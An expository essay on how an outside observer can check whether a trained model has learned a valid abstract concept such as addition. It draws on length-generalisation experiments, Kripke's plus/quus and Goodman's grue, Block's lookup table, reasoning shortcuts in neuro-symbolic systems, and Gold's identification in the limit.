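# Verifying from outside that a trained model has learned a valid abstract concept

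## What it means to have a concept and what an observer can see

Verifying a learned concept means establishing, from outside a trained model, that the model has learned the rule its designers wanted and will apply it correctly to untested cases. This is difficult because the model is trained on a finite number of examples instead of being given the rule explicitly, and the rule has to cover many more cases than that, often infinitely many. Computer scientists and philosophers have both worked on the problem, but they do not always define success the same way.

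Addition is a convenient case for asking what an observer can conclude from a network's answers, because everyone agrees on which answers are right. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new network design, describes an experiment in which six designs of neural network were trained to add pairs of numbers of one to eight digits. Each design was trained three times, from different random starting points, and all 18 resulting networks scored 100% on 256 sums kept back for testing.

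A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the result to other units. The adders in this experiment had between 25 and 29 million weights. Training feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats (2,000 times for these adders). The weights stay fixed after training, but the network's internal activity, which is what the units compute between a particular input and its output, changes with every input.

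A held-out test uses cases that were left out of training, so a model cannot score well by memorising answers. A distribution specifies how likely each case is to appear. Training and held-out cases normally come from the same distribution, which for these adders contained no number longer than eight digits.

The target rule is the rule the model is supposed to have learned, stated independently of the model. The domain is the set of cases the target rule is meant to cover. The observer is the person or program that tries to find out from outside what the model has learned.

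### Three claims about a model that passes

Someone who says that a network "has learned addition" may be claiming any of these:

- The model passed the tests. It gave the right answers on the cases somebody tried.
- The model is right on the whole domain, either without exception or except for a stated fraction of cases.
- The model's answers come from the concept, and not from a substitute that happens to agree with it.

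The 18 adders show that the test result is little evidence of how a network performs across the domain. At nine digits per number, one more than in training, the ordinary transformer (the design behind most current language models) fell to 58.6%, and one of the new designs reached 68.1%. At 32 digits every design averaged between 14% and 17%. These scores are the share of individual answer symbols that were correct, and the scoring program supplied the correct earlier symbols each time, so the share of completely correct sums would be lower still. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports whole-sum scores for networks trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits. The standard transformer fitted the training lengths but got no sums right at 100 digits.

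The domain needs to be stated before the test, because it is unfair to fault an adder for failing on nine-digit sums if nobody claimed it could handle them. But a model can also fail within a narrower domain. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a small network trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. Its average error was low, but it still failed on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry has to travel through several columns. Such sums are rare. With digits drawn at random, a carry that starts in the units column and crosses three further columns occurs about once in 2,200 sums, so a test of 256 random sums would contain no such case roughly nine times out of ten.

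A held-out test does not reliably rank two models. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), two networks tied at 100% on held-out cases of the training lengths. On somewhat longer inputs, one got 90.6% of them exactly right and the other 28.1%.

A complete test at short lengths may be no better than a sample at showing that a model has learned a concept. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) show this with controllers, small machines with a fixed number of internal states that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. Their correct controller for binary addition has 11 states. They also built a false one, with 14 states, that reproduces every step of every addition up to the training length of three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. No number of examples within that length can distinguish the two. (A related problem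 in philosophy compares plus with "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has worked out.) An observer also has no general way to calculate how long a test must be, because Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such machines and return a length up to which agreement guarantees agreement at all lengths.

If a domain is small enough, an observer can test every input. *NCPU* (2026) describes small networks that add binary numbers, and reports testing 13 of the four-bit adders on all 256 possible pairs of inputs. Eleven were correct on every pair, so for those eleven the claim about the whole domain holds without any statistical inference. It holds only for the answer read at step 128 of the computation, because the networks do not keep the sum steady if they run longer.

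An exhaustive check can show that a model's answers are all correct, but not how the model produces them. A printed table of 256 lines would pass an exhaustive check of four-bit addition by retrieval alone, and a model could do the same. An infinite domain rules out a finite table, but many different correct procedures remain possible. Real systems fall between a lookup table and a general procedure. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, cite an analysis of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that found it adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's rough size. They also note that a trained network may use a valid algorithm that no person would have written down. Whether such a network "has the concept of addition" depends partly on how it works and partly on what "concept" is taken to mean.

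### What counts as having the concept

A concept is abstract, as the term is used here, when it applies to a case because of some structure in it, regardless of its incidental features. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out what the change was. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a different rule, which was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes their colour, and delete the first two. This rule also fits all the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and under a different numbering it could pick out different shapes.

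A concept is valid when applying it gives the same result as the target rule on every case in the domain, so validity depends on the domain. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one of the numbers is negative. The child's concept of addition is valid for the positive numbers but not for the integers.

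A model's score can overstate or understate its grasp of an abstraction. Beger and colleagues found that when OpenAI's model o3 solved the puzzles correctly in text form, about 27% of its answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended abstraction. The figure for humans was about 7%, though roughly a fifth of their rules could not be classified. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, so it sometimes identified the rule but failed to apply it. These interpretations assume that the stated rule is a fair guide to how the model worked.

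The claim that answers come from the concept is the disputed one, because people disagree about what it means to have a concept. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that language research has mostly looked at whether systems can do tasks that seem to require understanding, and much less at intrinsic properties of the models. This approach is sensible, since we credit a child with addition when she solves moderately hard sums she has never seen, without examining her brain. But if having a concept is only a matter of ability, the claim about where the answers come from becomes the same as the claim about the domain, and we would have to say that the printed table has the concept of four-bit addition, which few people would want to do.

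Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, defend a more careful behavioural view. What matters, they hold, is what a system does and why, and not whether it stores vectors or explicit symbols. They take their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom concepts are building blocks of thought that cause what a thinker does, and turn them into four tests. Their test material is a set of artificial images in 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for instance, is any picture of smooth-edged ovals in a horizontal row. The tests ask:

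- whether the system's label changes when a defining feature of the picture changes, and otherwise stays put;
- whether one and the same detector finds "vertical" inside the network in classes the detector has never met;
- whether erasing one constituent, say the layout, leaves the shape and the stroke intact;
- whether erasing the layout also stops the system from telling apart classes that differ only in layout.

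Five image networks did well on the first three tests, though somewhat less well where the detectors had little variety to learn from. All five failed the last test because they still sorted pictures by layout at a rate far above chance after the erasure, even though the detector could no longer find the layout.

So something in those networks matched the concept but apparently did not produce the answers. Alternatively, the erasing tool may have missed part of it, since the tool removed only information of a simple linear kind. Lovering and Pavlick say that their test cannot separate these explanations. This behavioural view is also demanding. It concerns "what a system does and why", and the answers alone cannot show why, so three of the four tests examine or alter the network's internal activity.

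On the rival view, having a concept requires an identifiable internal representation. Its philosophical model is representationalism about belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarises this as the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. Freiesleben offers a version for concepts in networks. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the model meets instances of the concept, and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For addition, the part would have to be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would have to fail at sums it could do before. The part can be a variable, a parameter or a mathematical relation among them, so it need not be a single unit.

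Finding a representation inside a network helps an observer judge how the network will handle untried inputs. If its answers pass through a mechanism that adds, there is reason to expect the next answer to be right. But representations are hard to find. Observers usually identify a concept inside a network with a set of examples, and Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that examples never determine a meaning. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Its internal activity is therefore open to more than one interpretation, just as its answers are.

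In practice, the two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Both hold that correct answers are not enough and that the concept must play a causal role in producing them. They still disagree about how much the form of the mechanism matters. An observer who requires column-by-column carrying will say that Claude 3.5 Haiku lacks the concept of addition, while one who accepts any mechanism that produces correct answers may say that the model has it.

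### What the observer has to work with

What an observer can establish about a model depends on their access to it. With query access, the most limited kind, the observer can only choose inputs and see outputs. This was enough for the four-bit adders. With weight access, the observer can read and change any of the numbers inside the model, and can also run it, so weight access includes query access. Weight access also allows the observer to use probes (small models trained to read a property off another model's internal activity) and interventions, which alter that activity to see how the output changes.

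An observer with the training data can see which rules fit the examples equally well. Freiesleben describes a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An observer who has the photographs can notice the snow, but one who can only query the network has to guess that snow is worth testing.

An observer can also use a prover, which supplies arguments for the observer to check. The observer has to trust the checking but not the prover. Papazov and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to write their correctness proofs, then verified the arguments themselves and used programs to check the finite parts.

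Finally, the observer may know in advance that the model cannot exceed some complexity. A controller for binary addition with at most 11 states cannot be the 14-state impostor. But nobody has shown that there is no smaller impostor, so ruling them all out would require a proof about every controller with at most 11 states. The observer also learns little from a bound that is too loose, even when the model is fine. Papazov and colleagues trained larger networks with more than enough capacity for the false rule, and five out of six configurations still did well on very long sums.

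All these resources can yield evidence that makes a claim more likely. Some can also yield a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that guarantees the claim under stated assumptions. After training on numbers of at most three digits, the best controllers of Papazov and colleagues added two numbers of 5,000 nines each, getting all 50,070,010 steps of the computation right. This is very strong evidence, but not a certificate. An older network, the Neural GPU, handled random binary sums a hundred times longer than its training examples, but later tests found failures on long carries.

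Papazov and colleagues extracted small discrete controllers from some of their trained networks and give eight proofs that such a controller matches the correct algorithm on inputs of every length. These proofs apply only to the controllers. To extend the guarantee to the network itself, they assume, for one of their two methods, that the network's internal activity will keep following the extracted controller on every further input. They support this assumption by showing that the extracted controller stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. The guarantee for the network therefore depends on an assumption supported by empirical evidence rather than by proof.

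## Why correct answers do not single out one rule

A finite set of correct answers always fits more than one rule, as the false adding machine of Papazov and colleagues illustrates. The philosopher Saul Kripke had already made this point more generally in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number of 57 or more. Everyone has some limit of this kind, because there are infinitely many numbers and a life is finite. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quus:

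x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

According to the sceptic, she should answer 5 if she wants to go on as before. Even if she had correctly added all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers below the limit (57 × 57), her answers would also fit quus. It doesn't help that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" so that it gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more.

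Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but logic does not exclude it, so some fact about her ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might settle what she meant. Kripke goes through the candidates, including her dispositions, her inner experience and the images in her mind, and argues that none of them picks out plus. The missing fact would have to cover more than the sums she has done because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, we think of a rule as already determining the answer to every sum, including those nobody has attempted, although we learn it from only a few.

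An observer checking a trained model has an easier task than Kripke's speaker. The target rule is given, so the observer only has to determine whether the model's answers agree with it, not what the model "means" by the plus sign.

But the record of answers is just as inconclusive. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models, with training data replacing the speaker's past sums. They conclude that even a test on unusual cases shows only that the model has handled another finite set, and support this with experiments on arithmetic and quantifiers. Quus is also a much more plausible hypothesis about a network than about a person. The adders that scored 100% on sums of up to eight digits and went wrong at nine were following roughly that kind of rule.

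### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some future time t and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations disagree about emeralds first examined after t. Nobody expects those emeralds to be blue, and Goodman argued that the logical form of the evidence cannot explain why.

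Kripke himself noted the resemblance to Goodman's problem, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* calls it strange that he still credited Wittgenstein with a new form of scepticism. But Goodman takes the meanings of the words for granted and asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asks what settles the meanings.

An observer of a model faces Goodman's problem when predicting untested answers from tested ones. "Every answer I have checked was the sum" and "every answer I have checked was the quus result" can both be true. To prefer the first as a guide to the next answer, the observer needs something besides the answers, such as knowledge of how networks of this design usually behave.

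### Block's lookup table

Even if the observer somehow knew all the answers and they were all correct, they might not have come from the concept, as with the printed table of four-bit sums. Ned Block gave the standard example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that intelligence is a matter of how a system behaves.

Block's machine takes part in typed conversations of a fixed maximum length. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a first line, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second line. When the judge replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. It would do as well as its programmers in any conversation, including conversations about arithmetic. But Block holds that the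 machine itself has no intelligence, because it only looks things up.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, because the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. The objection matters more when an observer is judging a real model, which has limited storage. There are 10<sup>16</sup> ordered pairs of numbers with up to eight digits. The adders described earlier had at most 29 million weights, or less than a billion bits at 32 bits per weight, so none of them could have stored a separate answer for each pair.

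This argument depends on a limit on the model's size, which query access does not provide. It also rules out only a complete table, not a mixture of small tables and estimates like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Replies to the sceptic

The most discussed reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions. The speaker has never added 68 and 57, but even before anyone asked, she was disposed to answer 125, and on this view that disposition makes it true that she meant plus.

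The reply works better for a model than for a person. After training, the weights are fixed, and if the program always picks the most likely output, they determine the answer to every input the model can take. An observer with access to the weights can compute any of these answers exactly, and can easily rule out Kripke's original quus by running the model on 68 + 57.

Kripke's finitude objection to this is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.

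Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also reach beyond anything that will happen. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could stay just as it is in that story, whereas a person who could add such numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. We don't credit someone with the potential to be world chess champion because she would win with a brain that size. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this exchange.)

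Whether Boghossian's answer applies to a model depends on the model's design. A network with a fixed maximum input length would have to become a different network to answer anything longer. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues are more like the glass, because a longer sum takes more of the grid and more time but no change to the controller. The same is true of the networks the controllers came from only if those networks keep matching the controllers.

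An observer can also avoid the finitude objection by limiting the claim to sums that fit into the model. The model has a definite answer to each of these, so the remaining difficulty is the number of cases. At a million sums a second, checking every pair of numbers with up to eight digits would take more than 300 years.

A second objection to dispositions concerns mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means some other operation and gets it right. Jared Warren responds by counting only what people are stably disposed to do in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone can define "normal" tightly enough to exclude every operation like quus without mentioning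 what the speaker means.

This objection affects the claim that a model has learned the concept, but not the claim that it is right on its domain, since the target rule makes 28 wrong whatever rule the model follows. The five-digit adder that failed on long carries could be adding with occasional slips or correctly following a slightly different rule. Reading the weights may show how it handles carries, but someone still has to decide which departures from addition count as slips.

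#### Simplicity

Another reply is that plus is a simpler rule than quus. David Lewis (1983) gave this reply a metaphysical basis by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for what people mean. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or" that the definition of plus does not.

An outside observer has to infer which rule a model has learned, and simplicity serves rather well as evidence for that inference. One objection is that we know what we mean without inferring it from our past behaviour, so what we mean cannot depend on which hypothesis explains that behaviour most simply. This may be a good objection about a speaker's knowledge of her own meaning, but it does not apply to an observer who can only infer. The correct addition controller is smaller than the known impostor, so a training method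 that favoured machines with few states would tend to find the correct one.

Which rule is simplest depends on the language used to describe the rules. Goodman showed this by pairing "grue" with "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a clause about time to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue".

The same argument works in arithmetic. Let the partner of quus be an operation that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and gives their sum otherwise. In a language with basic words for quus and its partner, plus is the complicated operation, because it has to be defined as quus when both numbers are below 57 and as the partner otherwise.

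Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program does not remove the problem. By a standard theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be larger than the difference in program length between the two rules being compared.

For a trained network, the relevant language is set by its design and the training method, which make some functions easy to reach and others hard. Researchers call this its inductive bias. An observer can study it by training many networks and seeing what they learn. The adders described earlier gave mixed results. A preference for simple rules is therefore a fact about particular designs that an observer has to establish for each one, and it makes a claim more likely without certifying it. (Barman and colleagues also consider learning in the limit, where a learner's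 guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, and argue that this does not answer Kripke either.)

#### Shared practice

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially easy ones, and when his mistakes are not bizarre. This is useful because it tells us whom we can rely on. For example, if I want five apples, I need a grocer who counts the way I do.

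Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker remains subject to correction by other people, while a model under test faces a benchmark, which is a fixed list of past judgements. This is less true of models in use, because users complain and developers retrain. But retraining changes the weights, so what was learned about the old model may not hold for the new one. More importantly for verification, they also point out that a community's practice can settle which answers are correct, but not what produces them. Shared practice therefore gives the observer a target rule and a reason to care about it, but leaves open whether the model conforms to that rule on cases nobody has yet corrected.

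#### Other people

We credit other people, like the child mentioned earlier, with knowing how to add based on their answers, and it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Nunes and Antunes (2024) make this point against John Searle in *Machines of Meaning*. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Nunes and Antunes reply that if such behaviour does not justify crediting the room with understanding, similar behaviour does not justify crediting humans with it. They think the question cannot be settled without a definition of "understand" that provides a test, and they do not conclude that behaviour is sufficient.

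The comparison shows that we can't demand certainty. But we judge other people on more than their answers. We know that they have brains much like ours and learned arithmetic in much the same way, and we have long experience of how people go wrong. Someone who can add any two eight-digit numbers on paper can almost always add nine-digit ones. The networks described earlier could not generalize in this way, so the same test score was weaker evidence of what they had learned. We already have this background knowledge about people, but an observer has to establish it by experiment for each model design. Access to the weights partly makes up for this, because it lets the observer examine a network much more closely than anyone can examine a colleague's brain.

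### When no amount of data helps

The examples so far show two different problems. The first is a shortage of data. Testing 68 + 57 eliminates the original quus, and each further test eliminates infinitely many other wrong rules. On a finite domain, testing every input would in principle eliminate them all. The second is that different processes can give the same answers. Block's table gives the right answer every time, so more tests do not help rule it out. A property is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would settle it. On a domain the model can handle, its correctness is identifiable from its answers, but the process that produces them is not.

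Non-identifiability occurs in small networks that people actually train, and does not require an impossibly large table. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem in systems where a neural network reads concepts off an input, such as a picture, and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from those concepts. Training usually checks only the final answer, because labelling the concepts in every picture is expensive. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system answers correctly but reads the concepts wrongly.

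The simplest example uses two pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The system has to output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system still outputs the correct answer, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

| Bits in the pictures | Correct answer | Bits as the network reads them | System's answer |
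|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system misreads every bit but still answers every question correctly, because reversing both bits never changes whether they differ. Testing it on a million more pairs of pictures would therefore produce a million more correct answers. Training cannot correct the error either, because it adjusts the weights only in response to wrong answers. Preferring simpler rules doesn't help, since reading each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0 is no more complicated than reading them correctly.

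The mistake is harmless if the system only ever computes exclusive-or, but it matters if someone reuses the reader for another task. If that task is "and", which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the system will answer 0 for a pair of ones and 1 for a pair of zeros.

Marconato and colleagues describe a more serious version in driving. A car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. But if the same network controlled an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there were people in the road. Even in an ordinary car, the network's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light that isn't there. Shortcuts like this can occur whenever the rule can give correct answers from the wrong concepts. They aren't inevitable, but researchers have found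 them in many standard benchmarks.

The exclusive-or network has only swapped the names of zeros and ones. It still distinguishes them, so an observer with a few labelled pictures could swap the names back. But a network that looks at both pictures together could take a different shortcut, reading two ones as two zeros and "1, 0" as "0, 1". Its readings would then show only whether the bits differ, so renaming could not recover the bits themselves.

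### Conditions that exclude a shortcut

The formal account treats misreading as a function. Let g be the true concepts in an input, here a pair of bits, and let α(g) be what the network reads. Let β be the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer. The reading α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from g for at least one g and yet

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

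This makes it possible to count the shortcuts in a task. In the exclusive-or task, two pairs of bits lead to the answer 0 and two lead to 1. A network that examines both pictures together can read each pair as either of the two pairs that share its answer, and the answer stays the same. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible readings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. Renaming could repair only the three shortcuts that keep all four pairs distinct.

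One simplified driving task has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian), and seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". A network can mistake any of these seven for another and still answer correctly. If all eight combinations occur in training and nothing restricts the network, 7<sup>7</sup> readings give only correct answers. One of them is the intended reading, and the other 7<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 823,542 are shortcuts. In general, an answer that follows from M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of readings by M<sup>M</sup>.

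The formula also separates the two problems. Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. This is a shortage of data, and more sums would fix it. In the exclusive-or task, the training data already contain every combination, but the shortcuts remain.

Removing a shortcut that survives complete data requires changing something other than the amount of data, such as the rule. If the system had to output 2a + b, where a and b are the two bits, each of the four pairs would give a different answer, so any misreading would produce a wrong answer. Adding a second task also helps. A network that must get both exclusive-or and "and" right can still confuse "0, 1" with "1, 0", but the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to three.

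We can also restrict what the network can learn. If it has to read each picture separately, using the same function both times, only four functions are available: read correctly, reverse, always 0 and always 1. The last two make the exclusive-or always 0, which training would penalise, so reversal is the only shortcut left. Under the same restriction, adding digits has no shortcuts. If the network reads the digit d as α(d), the sum of two pictures of d is right only when 2α(d) = 2d, which means α(d) = d.

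This argument requires that pairs of identical symbols give different answers for different symbols. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but exclusive-or does not, since it gives 0 for both pairs. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023) that gives a guarantee for finite data when the condition holds. It assumes that the network reads each of k pictures separately with the same function, and that the functions it can learn are limited in complexity and include one that gets every answer right. With enough random examples, a network that makes no errors on them will then, with high probability, misread at most a fraction ε of the individual pictures. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>k</sup>, so with two pictures, halving ε takes about four times as many examples.

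Another theorem does not require separate reading. It assumes that each input has one correct reading, that each reading leads to one answer, and that the system cannot do equally well by dividing its confidence between readings that lead to different answers. Under these assumptions, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the answers perfectly across the whole data distribution must also read the concepts correctly across that distribution.

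Labelling the concepts directly also works, but it takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. An easier check is to train several networks on the same task and compare how they read the concepts. If they all give perfect answers but their readings differ, the task has shortcuts. If their readings match, the networks may still all have learned the same shortcut.

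Before any training, an observer can sometimes certify that a task's constraints allow only one reading of the concepts, using a procedure from Takemura and colleagues (2026). Marconato and colleagues call the procedure sound, meaning that it never approves a task that has a shortcut. But the certificate concerns the task, and to apply it to a particular model the observer must also know that the model's answers are right throughout the domain. Finite testing leaves that uncertain, for the reason Kripke's sceptic gave. With an ordinary language model, the observer would also first have to find where in the network to look for the concepts, because the model has no fixed logical rule and no labelled place where they appear.

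## How a learner can be right without anyone knowing when

A learner that keeps receiving examples can reach the correct rule and keep it for good, even though the examples never prove that the rule is correct. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold described this precisely in 1967. He was studying how a language can be learned from examples, but in his theory a language is any set of strings of symbols, and a rule is anything that sorts strings into members and non-members. Addition fits too, because "445+555=1000" is a member of the set of correct sums and "445+555=990" is not.

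Parity is a simpler rule, which makes the theory easier to follow. A string of 0s and 1s satisfies parity if it contains an even number of 1s, so 0110 satisfies it and 10 does not. The empty string also satisfies it, because zero is even.

### Gold's two kinds of success

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, restate Gold's definitions for a learner that receives its examples in order of length. It first sees the empty string with the correct label, then every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on. After each batch it may output a rule, written as a program. (Gold required success for any order of examples, as long as every string turns up eventually.) Gold distinguished two ways to succeed:

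- **Identification in the limit.** Whichever rule in a given class is the target, there is some length after which all the learner's guesses are correct.
- **Finite identification.** The learner may answer "pass" for as long as it likes. It must output a rule at some point, and any rule it outputs must be correct.

In finite identification, the learner outputs a rule only when that rule is certain to be right, so anyone watching knows when it has succeeded. Identification in the limit requires the learner to succeed at some point, but doesn't require that anyone can tell when.

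The learner that achieves identification in the limit has a list of all the rules in the class. After each batch, it returns the first rule on the list that agrees with every labelled example so far.

Suppose the target is the thousandth rule on the list. Some of the 999 rules above it may give the same answers as the target on every string, and returning one of those is not a mistake. Each of the others gets at least one string wrong. Take the shortest such string for each of these wrong rules. There are at most 999 of these strings, so one of them is the longest, and once the examples reach that length, the learner has rejected every wrong rule above the target. It never moves past the target, because the target always fits. From then on it returns the same correct rule, having changed its guess at most 999 times.

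The argument assumes that the labels are correct, that the target is on the list, and that a program can produce the list and run any rule in the list to get an answer. Many classes of rules meet these conditions, including the class of all rules that transformers with finite-precision numbers can decide. The class of all computable rules does not, because any program that lists them all must also list some programs that run forever.

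Gold also considered learners that see only members of the language. He found that such a learner cannot identify even the regular languages, those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. If its guess is too broad, no example will contradict it. An observer who can query a model is better off, because they can ask about any string.

Suppose Gold's learner settled on parity early and has seen all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 symbols. If its list of rules covers the regular languages, the list also contains "parity for strings of up to 20 symbols and the opposite for longer ones", a relative of quus. If that rule were the target, the examples so far and the learner's guesses would be the same, so neither the learner nor an onlooker who sees both can tell which rule is the target. The same problem arises at every other length, so a long period without a change of guess doesn't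 prove that the guess is right.

Chen and colleagues note that finite identification is possible only if every target in the class eventually becomes the only rule that fits the examples. Even a class as simple as all finite sets of strings fails this condition. If the target is the empty set, every example has the label "no", but a set containing one string longer than any seen so far also fits, so the learner can never safely stop.

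### Reliability without a signal

Philosophers have developed the work of Gold and of Hilary Putnam into a general theory of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* introduces it with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to learn whether all are black. Using a bold method, the ornithologist guesses "all black" after the first black raven and changes the answer only if a raven of another colour appears. Using a sceptical method, the ornithologist makes no guess until the evidence settles the question. If all the ravens are black, the bold method is right from the first guess, but the sceptical method never gives an answer. If they are not, both methods give the right answer when the first exception appears.

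In this theory, a method is reliable if it settles on the truth whatever the world is like. The bold method is reliable in this sense, but it never signals that it has finished. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

This approach also gives a reply to Goodman's puzzle that does not depend on whether "green" is simpler than "grue". There is a different version of grue for each time t. Someone who predicts "green" until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth, whether all emeralds are green or all are grue for some particular t. Someone who always predicts the next version of grue that fits the evidence will never settle on "green", even if it is true. Speakers of the grue language would have to agree, because the argument concerns which methods eventually succeed, not how anyone describes the colours. The argument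 assumes that green and the versions of grue are the only possibilities. Gold's learner can use its list in any order because every rule has only finitely many others above it, so "green" cannot come after all the infinitely many versions of grue.

But reliability in this sense doesn't constrain what a learner has learned after any particular number of examples. We could change Gold's learner so that it outputs nonsense for the first billion examples and then behaves as before, and it would still identify the same rules in the limit. A developer who proved that a training method identifies addition in the limit would have shown that enough training leads to addition, but not that a particular model has been trained enough.

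Some claims about a model can't be reliably settled even in the limit. One example is the claim that a model makes only finitely many mistakes over an infinite domain. No finite record could refute this, since the mistakes found so far might be all there are. To see why no method can reliably settle it in the limit, suppose the model answers correctly until the method outputs "finitely many", then incorrectly until it outputs "infinitely many", and so on. If the method ever stopped changing its output, the current run of correct or incorrect answers would continue forever and the output would be wrong. A reliable method would therefore have to keep changing its output, so it would never settle.

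### How long the examples have to be

To know when to stop, the learner or observer needs a length at which agreement so far guarantees agreement on all longer strings. Chen and colleagues define such a length using a limit on the size of the rules. Size could be the length of a program or the number of states in a machine, as long as there are only finitely many rules of each size. Let F<sub>c</sub> be the set of rules of size at most c. Its length complexity is

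N(F<sub>c</sub>) = the smallest n such that any two different rules in F<sub>c</sub> give different answers to some string of length at most n.

If the target has size at most c, only one rule within that size fits all the labelled strings up to this length. Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee success with shorter strings, because at any shorter length two different rules in F<sub>c</sub> agree on all the examples, and whichever one the learner guesses, the other might be the target. They also prove that Gold's learner doesn't need longer strings if its list goes from small rules to large ones, because every wrong rule listed before the target has failed by this length.

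The same number is useful to an observer who knows the target rule and wants to find out from the model's answers whether the model's rule is the same. If both rules have size at most c and they agree on every string up to length N(F<sub>c</sub>), they agree on all strings. Agreement on those strings therefore certifies that the model is right on its whole domain. The check requires only query access and a limit on the model's size, and it applies however the model was trained, because N(F<sub>c</sub>) depends on the class of rules and not on the learner.

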